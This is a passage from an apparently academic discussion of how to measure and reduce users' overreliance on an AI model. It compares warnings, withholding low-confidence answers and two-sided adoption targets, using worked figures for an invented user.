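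The guarantee of *c* − *e* has the same weakness. If every label is below the user's threshold, the user relies on nothing and the guarantee is vacuously true. Jain and colleagues' display of opposing arguments would also pass a test for overreliance, perhaps because raters ignored it.

Discouraging reliance can sometimes help the user. If the invented assistant withheld all its low-confidence answers, the user would keep their own answers to those 300 questions, and 220 of those answers are right. If the user still adopted about 77% of the high-confidence answers that contradict their own, their overall accuracy would rise to about 81%. Withholding removes only the low-confidence answers, which the user does better without, while the warning reduces reliance on good and bad answers alike.

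A two-sided target can distinguish these cases. Suppose users must adopt at least 65% of the assistant's right answers and at most 35% of its wrong ones when it contradicts them. The invented user adopts 70% and 50%. Under the signal detection model that Berger and colleagues use, a warning that made this user cautious enough to adopt only 35% of wrong answers would also lower adoption of right answers to about 56%. To meet both limits, the developer would have to help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. The four-figure label could do this, since a user who switched only when it showed that the assistant was probably right would adopt 81% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones.
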